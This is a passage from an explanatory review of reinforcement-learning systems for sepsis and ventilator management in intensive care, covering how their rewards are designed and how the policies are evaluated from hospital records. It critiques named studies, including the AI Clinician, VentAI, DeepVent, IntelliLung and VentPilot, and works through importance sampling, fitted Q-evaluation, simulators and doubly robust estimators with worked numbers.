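Newer offline methods lower the estimated value of unfamiliar treatments, which can cause the opposite problem. In the data that Nambiar and colleagues used, clinicians most often chose the lowest dose range of both fluid and vasopressor (27% of decisions), so a method that stays close to common choices may undertreat. They responded by sampling the rarer treatments more often during training. This doesn't change the recorded results of each treatment, so it cannot correct confounding. In the imaginary state, copying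 treated patients until there were as many of them as untreated patients would still leave mortality at 52% and 26%.

These biases do not always lead to less treatment. The AI Clinician recommended vasopressors more often than doctors gave them, and Komorowski and colleagues argue that a strong bias towards healthy, untreated patients would have made it recommend them less often. This is good evidence against the claim that the program generally avoids treatment, but the average could still hide undertreatment of particular patients. Errors in the timing of the data may also have made vasopressors look better than they were.

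### A patient with untreated low blood pressure

The best-known criticism of the AI Clinician centres on one such patient. Jeter and colleagues rebuilt the method with hourly steps and 5,366 MIMIC-III patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. Their chart of one patient shows blood pressure below 65 mmHg for much of the time between hours 20 and 35, while their version of the program recommended no treatment. They blamed the survival-only reward, the way patients were represented and the method of evaluation. They also noted that in the developers' results, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors usually scored higher than the doctors' policy.

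Komorowski and colleagues replied that the chart came from a very different model and that a single "cherry-picked" patient proves nothing. The patient was also unusual, since the real doctors had tolerated a blood pressure of 50 for more than ten hours with little change in vasopressor dose. The no-drug policy's score came only from patients who had received no drugs, who were the healthiest. That explanation is convincing, and it describes another case of confounding by severity, this time in the evaluation.

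One patient is weak evidence, but Festor and colleagues, from the AI Clinician's own team, later tested the same concern by defining four dangerous decisions and counting them across 984,269 decision points. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure, which is the pressure in the large veins near the heart and a rough guide to how full the circulation is.

| Patient's condition | Dangerous decision | Times the condition arose | How often doctors made the decision |
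|---|---|---|---|
| Mean blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor, little or no fluid | 29,089 | 54% |
| Mean blood pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and low central venous pressure | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Normal blood pressure, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid, high central venous pressure | Maximum fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

By this count, doctors made 21,489 dangerous decisions and the original AI Clinician made 20,079 dangerous recommendations. The program did better than the doctors on maximum vasopressor and maximum fluid, so most of its dangerous recommendations must have involved untreated low blood pressure. Jeter and colleagues were therefore right that it would sometimes leave very low blood pressure untreated, but doctors did so slightly more often.

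Festor and colleagues then changed the reward, subtracting 30 points for each dangerous decision. Survival and death are 200 points apart, so each penalty equals a drop of about 15 percentage points in the chance of survival. Dangerous recommendations fell to 18,929, 12% fewer than the doctors' total but only 6% fewer than before the change. If the reward had been the main cause, a penalty this large should have removed many more. One likely reason is that the program gives the same dose to all patients in the same state, even though their blood pressures differ.

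The team also reports that the change lowered the policy's estimated value only slightly, from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for doctors. These estimates are hard to believe. Without discounting, a value of 99.5 would mean that one patient in 400 dies, whereas nearly one in five of the AI Clinician's original patients died within 90 days.

Some of the "dangerous" decisions were probably sensible. Doctors tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients with low SOFA scores and low lactate, who were otherwise fairly well. They may also raise blood pressure deliberately after some kinds of brain haemorrhage. If the records do not show the reason, penalising these decisions teaches the program to avoid the right treatment for those patients.

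### Sudden changes of dose

Norepinephrine leaves the blood within minutes, so doctors adjust it gradually. A sudden increase can cause dangerously high blood pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm, and a sudden cut can make blood pressure collapse. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), a simulated benchmark built from hospital data, warns that policies based only on a patient's current state may change doses abruptly.

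Jia and colleagues measured how often this happens by retraining Raghu and colleagues' system, with its mixed reward, rather than testing the AI Clinician itself. Among 2,160 test patients, they counted those whose vasopressor dose went from zero to the highest of five levels in one step, or the reverse. Doctors had made such a change in 57 patients (2.6%), and the learned policy recommended one in 756 (35%). Because the recommendations were based on records of patients whose treatment doctors had chosen, the figure does not show exactly what would happen if someone followed the policy from the start, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

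A survival reward would not prevent large jumps in dose either. It penalises a jump only if the jump leads to deaths in the records, and doctors so rarely made large jumps that the records contain little evidence of the harm. Jia and colleagues added the latest change in dose to the patient's state and a penalty for large jumps to the neural network's loss function. The number of patients with a maximum jump fell to 170 (7.9%). The policy's estimated value also fell, from 10.9 to 8.07, compared with 7.16 for doctors. Some drop is unavoidable because the original policy maximises a reward that gives no credit for avoiding jumps.

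Because the experiment combined both changes, it cannot show which one worked. As printed, the penalty depends on the dose with the highest estimated value. Tiny adjustments to the network don't change that dose, so the penalty would provide no signal for ordinary training. Either the code differs from the formula or most of the improvement came from the extra information in the state.

### Is the reward or the data at fault?

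The reward clearly causes some of these failures. Counting only deaths in intensive care is wrong however good the records are, and a designer can fix it by counting deaths up to day 90. The failure in the imaginary state with 120 patients clearly comes from the data. The reward there is correct, and separating moderate from severe patients would be enough to make the program treat everyone.

A faulty reward and faulty data are hard to tell apart in practice, because changing the reward can hide a fault in the data. In the imaginary state, a 51-point penalty for withholding treatment would also make the program treat everyone, so a researcher might conclude that the old reward was the problem. But the penalty is equivalent to about 25 percentage points of mortality. If it also applied in a state where treatment was harmful, the program would keep treating patients even if that raised their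 mortality from 20% to 40%.

A survival reward may favour treatments that leave patients disabled. Researchers cannot check for this using hospital records that end at discharge, because those records do not measure disability six months later. Adding disability to the reward would therefore require new data.

Changing one part of the design at a time helps to find the cause of a failure. Gottesman and colleagues found that a program that could only decide when to put patients on a ventilator did so noticeably more often than doctors. When they also let the program choose fluids and vasopressors, the overuse disappeared. The program had been identifying patients who needed more care and giving them the only treatment available. Without the second test, the overuse might have been mistaken for a fault in the reward.

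Liu and colleagues also changed one thing at a time when they compared rewards. Adding predicted risk to the survival reward reduced vasopressor use in septic shock, which one would not expect if the survival-only reward had caused the undertreatment of the sickest patients. This doesn't prove that confounding caused the undertreatment, because the predicted risk came from the same records and could carry the same bias.

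## What goes wrong when ventilator settings are rewarded for oxygen levels or time off the ventilator?

Patients on ventilators often die of their underlying illness whatever the settings, so a death is weak evidence of whether the settings were right. Designers of ventilator policies have therefore tried replacing survival with rewards based on vital signs, severity scores, oxygen levels and time off the ventilator.

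### Three settings and a tube

Suppose the woman with pneumonia gets worse and needs a ventilator, a machine that pushes gas into her lungs through a tube in her windpipe. Her doctors set the *tidal volume*, the size of each breath. They scale it to the weight expected for her height, because lungs don't grow when a person gains weight. The formula in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* (Peine, Hallawa and colleagues, 2021) gives a woman 165 cm tall an expected weight of 57 kg, so a tidal volume of 6 mL/kg is about 340 mL. The doctors also set the *positive end-expiratory pressure* (PEEP), the pressure kept in her lungs between breaths, and the *oxygen fraction*, the share of oxygen in the gas.

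Large breaths and high pressures can injure the lung. Smaller breaths are gentler but remove less carbon dioxide. If PEEP is too low, parts of the lung collapse. Raising it holds those parts open but can overexpand others and destabilise the circulation. More oxygen in the gas corrects low blood oxygen but can be toxic.

Doctors also have to decide when to take the tube out (extubation). *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation* (Prasad, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) links prolonged ventilation to pneumonia, delirium, drug dependence and higher mortality. If the tube comes out too early, doctors may have to put it back within two or three days, which is distressing and can lengthen the patient's stay.

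### Rewarding extubation

The program that Prasad and colleagues built controls both ventilation and sedation, with a new decision every ten minutes. Its reward has seven constants:

| What happens in the step | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|
| Vital signs such as heart rate and blood pH stay in range | reward scaled by $C_1$ |
| A vital sign changes by more than 20% | penalty scaled by $C_2$ |
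| The tube comes out | $+C_3$ |
| The patient stays off the ventilator | $+C_4$ |
| The patient is off the ventilator but fails an extubation criterion | $-C_5$ for each criterion |
| The patient stays on the ventilator | penalty set by $C_6$ |
| The tube goes back in | $-C_7$ |

The criteria, which came from clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania's hospital, were a PEEP of 8 cmH₂O or less, an oxygen fraction of 50% or less, and a blood oxygen saturation of at least 88%. Prasad and colleagues don't give the constants, though they acknowledge that their methods were quite sensitive to them.

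The agent receives the bonus $C_3$ as soon as the tube comes out, before anyone knows whether the patient can manage without it. If $C_3$ is much larger than $C_7$, repeatedly removing and replacing the tube earns more reward than leaving it out, which is the same kind of loop as the lactate cycle.

The vital-sign term also has a scaling problem. As printed, it applies an S-shaped curve, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, to the distance between a reading and its limit, measured in the reading's own units. A heart rate that rises from 120 to 140, past the limit of 130, changes the term by about 1. A blood pH that falls from a normal 7.4 to a life-threatening 7.0 changes it by at most 0.1, because the two values differ by only 0.4. Unless the code rescaled the readings first, the reward would barely respond to severely acidic blood.

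Prasad and colleagues trained the program on 1,800 MIMIC-III admissions and tested it on 664. They left out patients who died in hospital, reasoning that weaning had little to do with the deaths. That may be true of most of those deaths, but the rule also excludes anyone who died in hospital because the tube came out too early.

The policy's ventilation decisions matched the hospital's in roughly 85% of steps. In admissions where they matched throughout, no patient had to be reintubated, and reintubation generally became more common as the decisions diverged. This is weak evidence for the policy, because patients who recover smoothly are both easier to predict and less likely to need reintubation. Prasad and colleagues don't report whether the policy would extubate earlier or later than doctors did. The best time to extubate also can't be determined from the records, because a patient successfully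 extubated at noon may have been ready the day before.

Meeting the standard criteria for extubation doesn't guarantee that it will succeed. Hornick (2026), in *Machine learning deems low-risk extubation failure as high*, reports that a machine-learning model rated 18.7% of extubated adults as high-risk for failure even though they met the traditional low-risk criteria. These ratings are predictions, not observed failures, but they suggest caution about using the criteria as a final test. Chang and Kuo, in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings*, compare seven algorithms under five reward designs and judge them by whether they meet extubation guidelines. A policy could do well on that test and still extubate some patients too soon.

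### VentAI

VentAI, a system from Peine and colleagues, chooses ventilator settings every four hours for up to 72 hours. It picks one of seven ranges each for tidal volume, PEEP and oxygen fraction, which makes 343 combinations. Its only reward is +100 if the patient survives and −100 if not, with survival measured at 90 days in MIMIC-III and at hospital discharge in eICU.

The team built the system on 11,943 periods of ventilation from MIMIC-III and tested it on another 25,086 from eICU. They estimated average returns of 83.3 and 84.1 for VentAI, compared with 51.1 for doctors. The advantage was only about half as large when they used the doctors' observed results as the comparison. The published counts for 36,225 test decisions work out as follows:

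| Setting | Share of doctors' decisions | Share of VentAI's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Breaths of 2.5 to 5 mL/kg | 0.1% | 7% |
| Breaths of 5 to 7.5 mL/kg | 17% | 52% |
| Breaths of 7.5 to 10 mL/kg | 62% | 31% |
| PEEP of 0 to 5 cmH₂O | 45% | 32% |
| Oxygen fraction of 50 to 55% | 5% | 12% |
| Oxygen fraction above 55% | 6% | 3% |

The move towards breaths of 5 to 7.5 mL/kg agrees with ARMA and guidelines, which recommend 6 mL/kg in acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) and less than 8 in other patients. The rise in very small breaths, which the study's abstract doesn't mention, is more worrying. Doctors chose 2.5 to 5 mL/kg about 47 times and VentAI about 2,450 times. A 2013 trial that Peine and colleagues cite did use breaths of about 3 mL/kg, but it combined them with a machine that removes carbon dioxide from the blood, an option VentAI doesn't have. A program trained with a survival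 reward can't learn that tiny breaths are dangerous if hardly any patients in the records received them.

According to the abstract, VentAI avoided oxygen fractions above 55%. But it chose 45 to 55% so much more often than doctors that it gave more than 45% oxygen in about 2,100 more decisions than they did.

Peine and colleagues also describe two patients who died and report that VentAI's settings "resulted in a reward of +96 and +98". Those rewards are predictions, since nobody used the settings. The actual reward was −100 in both cases. The team suggests that a reward based on something like the risk of lung injury might tie the score more directly to the ventilator.

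### DeepVent

*Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2022) uses the same database and the same three settings for a system called DeepVent. The system receives +1 if the patient is alive at 90 days and −1 if not. It also receives intermediate rewards based on changes in APACHE II, a severity score that rises as measurements such as temperature, blood pressure and blood pH move away from normal. Kondrup and colleagues removed oxygen fraction and breathing rate from the score so that the system couldn't earn points just by choosing normal-looking settings. This avoids the fault in SOFA-based rewards, where the score includes the vasopressor dose.

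The printed formula subtracts the old score from the new one and divides by the score's range. Because a higher score is worse, the formula rewards deterioration, the opposite of the stated aim. The code may well have the right sign even if the printed formula does not.

The discount factor is a more serious problem. Kondrup and colleagues tried five values and chose 0.75 per four-hour step. For a patient with 18 decisions, the survival reward then contributes only 0.75¹⁷, or about 0.0075, to the return at the first decision. The difference between survival and death is twice that, 0.015. Under the standard APACHE II points, the nine remaining variables have a combined range of about 44 points, so a one-point change in the severity score during the first four hours changes the return by 0.023, more than the difference between survival and death.

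Kondrup and colleagues used fitted Q-evaluation, which estimates returns from records, to compare DeepVent with doctors. DeepVent scored 0.743 and doctors scored 0.502, out of a maximum of 1. Without the intermediate reward, DeepVent scored 0.729. The doctors' score is impossible at a discount factor of 0.75 unless most records lasted well under a day, so the evaluation probably used a factor closer to 1. If so, the researchers scored DeepVent on a different objective from the one it learned to pursue.

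DeepVent mostly recommended breaths of 5 to 7.5 mL/kg and PEEP of 0 to 5. A standard algorithm trained for comparison often chose breaths above 15 mL/kg, larger than those given to the higher-mortality group in the ARMA trial. DeepVent's safer breaths probably came more from its training method, which lowers the estimated value of treatments that are rare in the data, than from its reward.

VentAI also moved away from PEEP settings of 0 to 5, while DeepVent usually chose them, yet each study presents its result as consistent with clinical evidence. Both choices have some support. Doctors commonly start at 5, but Peine and colleagues cite pooled trials that support higher levels in moderate or severe ARDS.

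### More deaths and a better score

Ventilator-free days seem to solve the problem of choosing between survival and time on the machine, because they count both. In the usual version, a survivor scores 28 minus the days spent on the ventilator, and a patient who dies within 28 days scores zero. If a policy has mortality $m$ and its survivors spend an average of $d$ days on the ventilator, with nobody exceeding 28, its average score is

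$$\text{VFD} = (1 - m)(28 - d)$$

Consider two imaginary policies:

| | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 10% | 14% |
| Days on the ventilator among survivors | 12 | 8 |
| Average ventilator-free days | 0.90 × 16 = 14.4 | 0.86 × 20 = 17.2 |

A program rewarded for ventilator-free days would choose Y over X, although four more patients in every hundred die under Y. Mortality under Y could double from 14% to 28% before its score fell to X's 14.4. Starting from X, shortening ventilation by one day offsets a rise in mortality of about five percentage points.

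The best defence of ventilator-free days as a measure comes from *IntelliLung* (Yousuf, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a European project to advise doctors on ventilator settings. It argues that mortality depends heavily on the underlying disease and the patient's other conditions, while time on the ventilator is more directly linked to the settings. Getting survivors off the ventilator sooner also benefits them, since long ventilation weakens the diaphragm and leads to infections. Large trials use the measure for these reasons. A recent example, described in The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, compared automated with conventional ventilation and found no increase in ventilator-free days.

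This defence works better for trials than for rewards. A trial reports deaths separately, so a doctor reading about X and Y would see the 10% and the 14%. In ARMA, small breaths improved both parts of the measure, so combining them hid nothing. A program receives only the combined number. If some policies shorten ventilation but cause more deaths, the reward does not train it to avoid them.

One remedy is to subtract a separate penalty, $\lambda$, for each death:

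$$\text{score} = (1 - m)(28 - d) - \lambda m$$

X then scores $14.4 - 0.10\lambda$ and Y scores $17.2 - 0.14\lambda$, so X scores higher only if $\lambda$ is above 70. With a penalty of 28, the most ventilator-free days anyone can have, Y still leads by 13.3 to 11.6. With a penalty of 100, X leads by 4.4 to 3.2. No one can work out the right penalty from hospital records, because it depends on how much extra time on a ventilator people would accept to avoid a death.

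Ranking death below every other result doesn't necessarily help. Suppose each patient under X is paired at random with one under Y, a survivor always beats a patient who died, and the shorter time on the ventilator decides between two survivors. If every survivor has the average duration for their policy, Y wins 86% of pairs and X wins 12.6%. Both patients survive in most pairs, so time on the ventilator usually decides which one wins.

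### IntelliLung

Doctors helped to choose IntelliLung's patient measurements, settings and rewards. The program makes hourly decisions about six settings, including the three in VentAI. Yousuf and colleagues used records of 12,572 patients and more than 1.25 million hours of ventilation, from MIMIC-IV, eICU and a European database called HiRID. The hourly reward is

$$r = r_{\text{range}} - 1 + w\,\frac{\text{VFD}}{28}$$

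where $w$ is a weight and $r_{\text{range}}$ is the weighted share of seven measurements that are within these limits:

| Measurement | Range | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pH | 7.3 to 7.45 | 2 |
| Mean arterial pressure (mmHg) | 60 to 109 | 1 |
| Oxygen pressure in arterial blood (mmHg) | 55 to 80 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation, blood sample (%) | 88 to 96 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation, skin sensor (%) | 88 to 96 | 2 |
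| Carbon dioxide pressure (mmHg) | 28 to 55 | 2 |
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 70 to 109 | 1 |

Three of the seven measure oxygen in the blood, and together they make up half the weight. If the woman with pneumonia has a saturation of 97% and an oxygen pressure of 90 mmHg, which would be healthy in someone breathing ordinary air, she is outside all three ranges and scores 0.5, even with everything else in range. She gets the same score at a saturation of 75% and an oxygen pressure of 40 mmHg, which are dangerously low. If her oxygen is in range but her mean blood pressure falls to 40 mmHg, she scores 0.92.

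Each limit makes sense as a target, since doctors try to avoid giving too much oxygen, but a reading just outside the range gets the same penalty as one far outside it. UK-ROX detected no difference in survival between a 90% target and usual care, so a penalty this large for a saturation of 97% is hard to justify.

IntelliLung also departs from the usual definition of ventilator-free days by giving patients who come off the ventilator and later die credit for the days in between. A patient who comes off on day 5 and dies on day 25 scores 20, more than the 16 for a patient who comes off on day 12 and survives. Yousuf and colleagues chose this version to distinguish patients who die after leaving the ventilator from those who die on it. The count does stop if the tube has to go back in, which discourages early extubation.

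The −1 in the formula penalizes each hour on the ventilator. This stops the program from collecting range rewards by keeping stable patients on the machine. The last term is also added every hour, because a single reward at the end had little influence on early decisions unless it was large enough to make the range reward negligible. Yousuf and colleagues argue that adding the term hourly doesn't encourage long ventilation, because it shrinks to zero as ventilation approaches the 28-day limit.

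That argument doesn't account for the number of rewards growing with time on the ventilator. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, a survivor receives about $36w$ for two days on the ventilator and about $61w$ for a week. Suppose the range reward averages 0.7, so that each hour also loses 0.3. The week then scores higher than the two days whenever $w$ is above about 0.5. If $w$ is below about 0.38, the early-death problem of the Magni reward returns, and dying on the ventilator within four hours scores higher than recovering after a week, because death ends the hourly losses.

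Yousuf and colleagues don't give the value of $w$, but their results suggest that early death could score well. They estimated the doctors' average return at −8.83, while a patient who dies on the ventilator within four hours can't score below −3.9. This follows from how the reward is defined, and the study doesn't show a policy exploiting it. For algorithms that choose from fixed combinations of settings, the team removed every combination absent from the records, which cut the options from 26,880 to 1,870 but would leave in any unsafe combinations that doctors had used.

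The three learned policies had estimated returns between −6.90 and −3.02, all better than the doctors' −8.83. The highest-scoring policy differed most from recorded care, and the team thought doctors would be most likely to accept the −6.90 policy, which stayed closest to it. Even a policy whose overall mix of breath sizes resembled the doctors' could assign those sizes to different patients. When Yousuf and colleagues accounted for the patient's condition and other settings, they found a much larger mismatch than in the overall mix.

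They also compared their reward with one that combined the safe ranges with ±100 for survival. The program's value estimates had a correlation of 0.37 with the range reward under their design and 0.04 under the other. A large survival reward can therefore leave hourly rewards with little influence on the value estimates. The higher correlation doesn't show that patients would do better under their design, because the range reward is part of what the program was trained to maximise.

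*Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL with Hybrid Actions*, the later conference paper by Yousuf, Li and colleagues, selects the reward by multi-objective optimisation, searching for one that serves several goals at once. The team reports a more even balance between the clinical goals, but someone still has to decide whether an even balance is right, particularly when one goal is avoiding death. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also fault rewards based on mortality and instead combine indicators of lung injury with a severity score. These indicators respond more directly to the ventilator settings than survival does, but they too are surrogates.

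### VentPilot

In October 2026, Lee and colleagues published VentPilot in the *Journal of Intensive Care*. The system learns ventilator settings from patient records and accounts for intensive care doctors' preferences. Azra Bihorac, whose own group works on such methods, gives the main results in a commentary, *VentPilot's ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026). The study covered 4,296 adults: 3,002 for development, 283 for testing at Seoul National University Hospital and 1,011 for testing at the Mayo Clinic. Patients whose care more closely resembled VentPilot's advice had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at Mayo, after weighting to make the groups more comparable.

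These differences are very large compared with ARMA, where small breaths added only about two ventilator-free days. If a typical survivor has 20 ventilator-free days, a gain of 5.0 days from survival alone would mean 25 fewer deaths per hundred patients. Some or all of the gain could instead come from shorter ventilation, and the combined number doesn't show how much.

No patient in the study received treatment guided by VentPilot, so the gap may reflect which patients were easier to treat. Suppose that patients with a straightforward illness average 20 ventilator-free days and difficult cases average 8, whatever the settings. If three quarters of the high-agreement group are straightforward, compared with one third of the low-agreement group, the averages are 17 and 12, a five-day difference with no benefit from the advice. Weighting may not remove such a difference because, as Nonalgorithmic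 notes, a doctor may have chosen a setting because of a change that the data captured poorly.

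## How is a treatment policy evaluated without trying it on patients?

The VentPilot results come from comparing patients whose care happened to resemble the program's advice with patients whose care did not. A more formal approach, off-policy evaluation, uses past records to estimate how well a policy would have done, even though no doctor ever followed it. Off-policy methods differ in how they estimate what would have happened after treatments the doctors did not give.

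### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reweights the recorded patients so that, as a group, they resemble patients treated under the new policy. Suppose that in some state doctors give a vasopressor to one patient in five, while the new policy would give it to everyone. Each treated patient then counts five times and each untreated patient counts zero. Over a whole course of treatment, these ratios multiply:

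$$\hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n G_n, \qquad w_n = \prod_{t=0}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $G_n$ is the return of patient $n$, $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action, and $\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that doctors would.

With enough patients, the estimate is correct, provided that doctors sometimes chose every treatment the new policy would choose and that the recorded state includes everything that affected both their choice and the outcome. The method also needs the probability that doctors would choose each treatment, which hospitals don't record. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tang and Wiens, 2021) describes the usual substitutes: counting how often doctors chose each action in a state, or training a model to predict their choices. Small errors in these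 probabilities also multiply. If doctors choose an action half the time but the model estimates 40%, a patient with 18 decisions that match the new policy gets a weight about 55 times too large.

Long treatments make the weighted estimate unreliable even when the probabilities are exactly right. Suppose the new policy always recommends one action, and doctors chose that action half the time. A patient whose 18 decisions over three days all match the policy gets a weight of 2¹⁸, or 262,144, and a patient with any mismatch gets a weight of zero. Only one patient in 262,144 would match throughout, so a test set of a few thousand would probably contain none, and the estimate would be zero. If one of 3,855 patients did match and survived, the estimate would be about +6,800, although the highest possible value is +100. Jiang and Li (2015) warn in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement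 Learning* that the variance easily grows exponentially with the number of steps. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) notes that the variance must grow exponentially under some additional assumptions.

A per-decision version weights each reward only by the decisions made up to that point:

$$\hat V_{\text{PDIS}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, w_{n,0:t}\; r_{n,t}$$

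A reward for lactate in the first window then requires one matching decision instead of 18. A survival reward at the end still requires all 18, so this version does not help with rewards like the AI Clinician's. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that it does not always reduce the variance even with intermediate rewards.

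Another common fix is to soften the policy, so that it gives its recommended action 99% of the time and spreads the other 1% over the remaining 24 actions. A mismatch then no longer makes the weight zero, but the weight is still about 2,400 times smaller than it would be for a match, if doctors chose the two actions equally often. Softening also changes the policy being evaluated, because over 18 decisions about one patient in six would receive at least one treatment picked at random.

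### Weighted importance sampling and effective sample size

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_n w_n G_n}{\sum_n w_n}$$

The result is an average of returns that patients really had, so it can't fall outside the possible range. It can still depend almost entirely on one person. Take four patients:

| Patient | Weight | Return | Weight × return |
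|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +100 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | +100 | +50 |
| C | 0.5 | −100 | −50 |
| D | 9 | +100 or −100 | +900 or −900 |

The weights add up to 10. The estimate is +90 if D lived and −90 if D died. Ordinary importance sampling would give +225 or −225.

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients that a weighted estimate is worth. The usual formula is

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_n w_n\right)^2}{\sum_n w_n^2}$$

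which here gives 100 / 81.5, or about 1.2 patients. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, point out that this formula is itself a loose approximation. It never falls below 1, even for an estimate with infinite variance, and it ignores outcomes.

The problem is just as severe in real records. When Gottesman and colleagues tested a learned sepsis policy on data from 3,855 patients, only 25 patients on average had a weight above zero. They used that count as the effective sample size, and the formula above would give the same number or a lower one. Even if all 25 counted equally and mortality was near 21%, as in the full data, the estimated mortality would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

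Those 25 patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour windows compared with 13 for all patients, because a short stay offers fewer chances for the doctors' choices to differ from the policy's. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients throughout. In the same study, the selection of healthier patients made a never-treat policy look best under a weighted estimator, much as in the AI Clinician's results.

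Dividing by the sum of the weights also introduces a bias. With one patient, the weight cancels out and the estimate is that patient's return, which on average equals the value of the doctors' policy. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) explains that, for a related estimator, the expected result moves towards the new policy's value as patients are added. A small effective sample can therefore make a dangerous policy look about as good as current care.

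### Fitted Q-evaluation

Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced a method that needs neither matching patients nor the doctors' probabilities. It estimates $Q(s,a)$, the expected return after giving treatment $a$ in state $s$ and following the new policy from then on:

1. Start with an arbitrary function $Q_0$.
2. For every recorded step, add the reward that followed to the current estimate for the next state, assuming the new policy chooses the treatment there:

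$$y = r + \gamma\, Q_{k-1}\bigl(s', \pi(s')\bigr)$$

3. Train a model to predict $y$ from the state and the treatment given, and call it $Q_k$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, so that each round looks one decision further ahead.
5. Average $Q\bigl(s_0, \pi(s_0)\bigr)$ over the patients' first states.

In step 2 of fitted Q-evaluation, the next state comes from the record but the next treatment comes from the policy. If doctors hardly ever gave that treatment in that state, the model has to extrapolate from other patients, and the next round uses its guess as data. If the model overestimates every target by 2 points, then after 18 rounds with a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate is about 33 points too high. When survival and death are 200 points apart, that error is equivalent to roughly 16 fewer deaths per hundred patients. Importance sampling weights at least show when evidence is scarce, whereas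 fitted Q-evaluation can produce a stable, precise-looking number even when the data include no relevant patients.

Despite this, it ranked policies better than the alternatives in Tang and Wiens' simulated sepsis task. It is also safer than using the learning algorithm's own value estimates, which are too high wherever the algorithm picked a treatment that looked good by luck.

### Simulated roll-outs

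A designer can also build a simulator from the records and run the policy in it. With clustered states, the simulator is a table of how often each treatment led from one state to another:

$$\hat P(s' \mid s, a) = \frac{\text{count}(s, a, s')}{\text{count}(s, a)}, \qquad \hat V = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r_t^{(m)}$$

The program starts a simulated patient in a recorded first state, looks up the policy's treatment for that state and draws the next state from the table. It repeats the last two steps until the patient survives or dies. The estimate is the average return over $M$ such patients. This method assumes that the current state contains all relevant information about the past and that the counts are large enough to be reliable.

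Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, rebuilt the AI Clinician and compared its simulated patients with doctors' notes. One real patient died of respiratory failure caused by lung cancer and pneumonia. In all five simulations from the same starting state, the patient was alive at 90 days, although the policy could only adjust fluids and vasopressors. Of the simulated patients who left intensive care and survived, 52.8% were on a vasopressor in their last window, compared with 4.9% in the training records.

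Many simulated stays were also too short. The original method cut off long records after 20 steps and attached the 90-day outcome there, as if the patient had left. The simulator doesn't track how many steps have passed, so it spreads those artificial endings over the whole stay. The AI Clinician's developers had checked the average length of stay, but that may not reveal the problem.

Small sample sizes were another problem. In one patient state, the policy recommended a large dose of vasopressor and fluid that only six patients had received. All six survived, compared with 148 of the 161 who had the most common treatment. Even if both treatments had the same 92% survival rate, there would be about a 60% chance that all six patients survived.

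Doctors use some treatments too rarely for their effects to be estimated from patient records, so the designer of a simulator has to assume what those treatments do. The simulated ICU-Sepsis benchmark has 17,825 combinations of state and treatment, but doctors used only 2,238 of them often enough for its builders to estimate the result. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) compares two ways to fill in the rest. If a rare treatment works like the average of the common ones, a policy that picks treatments at random has a 78% survival rate, the same as doctors. If a rare treatment always kills, the survival rate is 1% for random treatment and 42% for the doctors' own policy. Both assumptions are unrealistic, but the records don't contain enough data to choose a more realistic one between them, so Alif and colleagues recommend reporting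 a range for each policy. Among pairs of policies in which at least one used rare treatments, the records alone were enough to determine which was better in only 6.6%.

### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust estimation starts with a model's prediction and uses importance weights to correct it. Jiang and Li calculate it backwards from the last decision:

$$D_t = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t\,\bigl[\,r_t + \gamma D_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t, a_t)\,\bigr]$$

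$\hat Q$ usually comes from fitted Q-evaluation or a simulator, $\hat V$ is the average of $\hat Q$ over the new policy's choices, and $\rho_t$ is the importance ratio for one step. The bracketed term is the difference between the patient's result and the prediction.

Suppose 100 similar patients each need one decision. The policy would give them all a drug that doctors gave to half of them at random. The model predicts a return of +60, but 30 of the 50 treated patients live and 20 die, so the real average is +20. The treated patients fall short of the prediction by 40 on average, and each has a weight of 2. Averaged over all 100 patients, the correction is −40, which brings the estimate to the correct value of +20. If the model had been right and the weights wrong, the prediction errors would have averaged zero, so the weights would not have distorted the estimate. The method is called doubly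 robust because it works if either the model or the weights are right.

Over 18 decisions, however, the correction uses the same weights as importance sampling, and these can become extremely large. Researchers limit them by dividing each weight by the sum of the weights, as Thomas and Brunskill proposed, or by capping them. This weakens the correction, so the model's errors affect the estimate more. Gottesman and colleagues found that a weighted doubly robust estimate rated their learned policy above doctors, but the policy had no clear lead under a weighted estimate that used no model. Their simulator had greatly overestimated the policy's value at about 70, which would require that nobody died and that the average stay fell from 13 windows to about seven.

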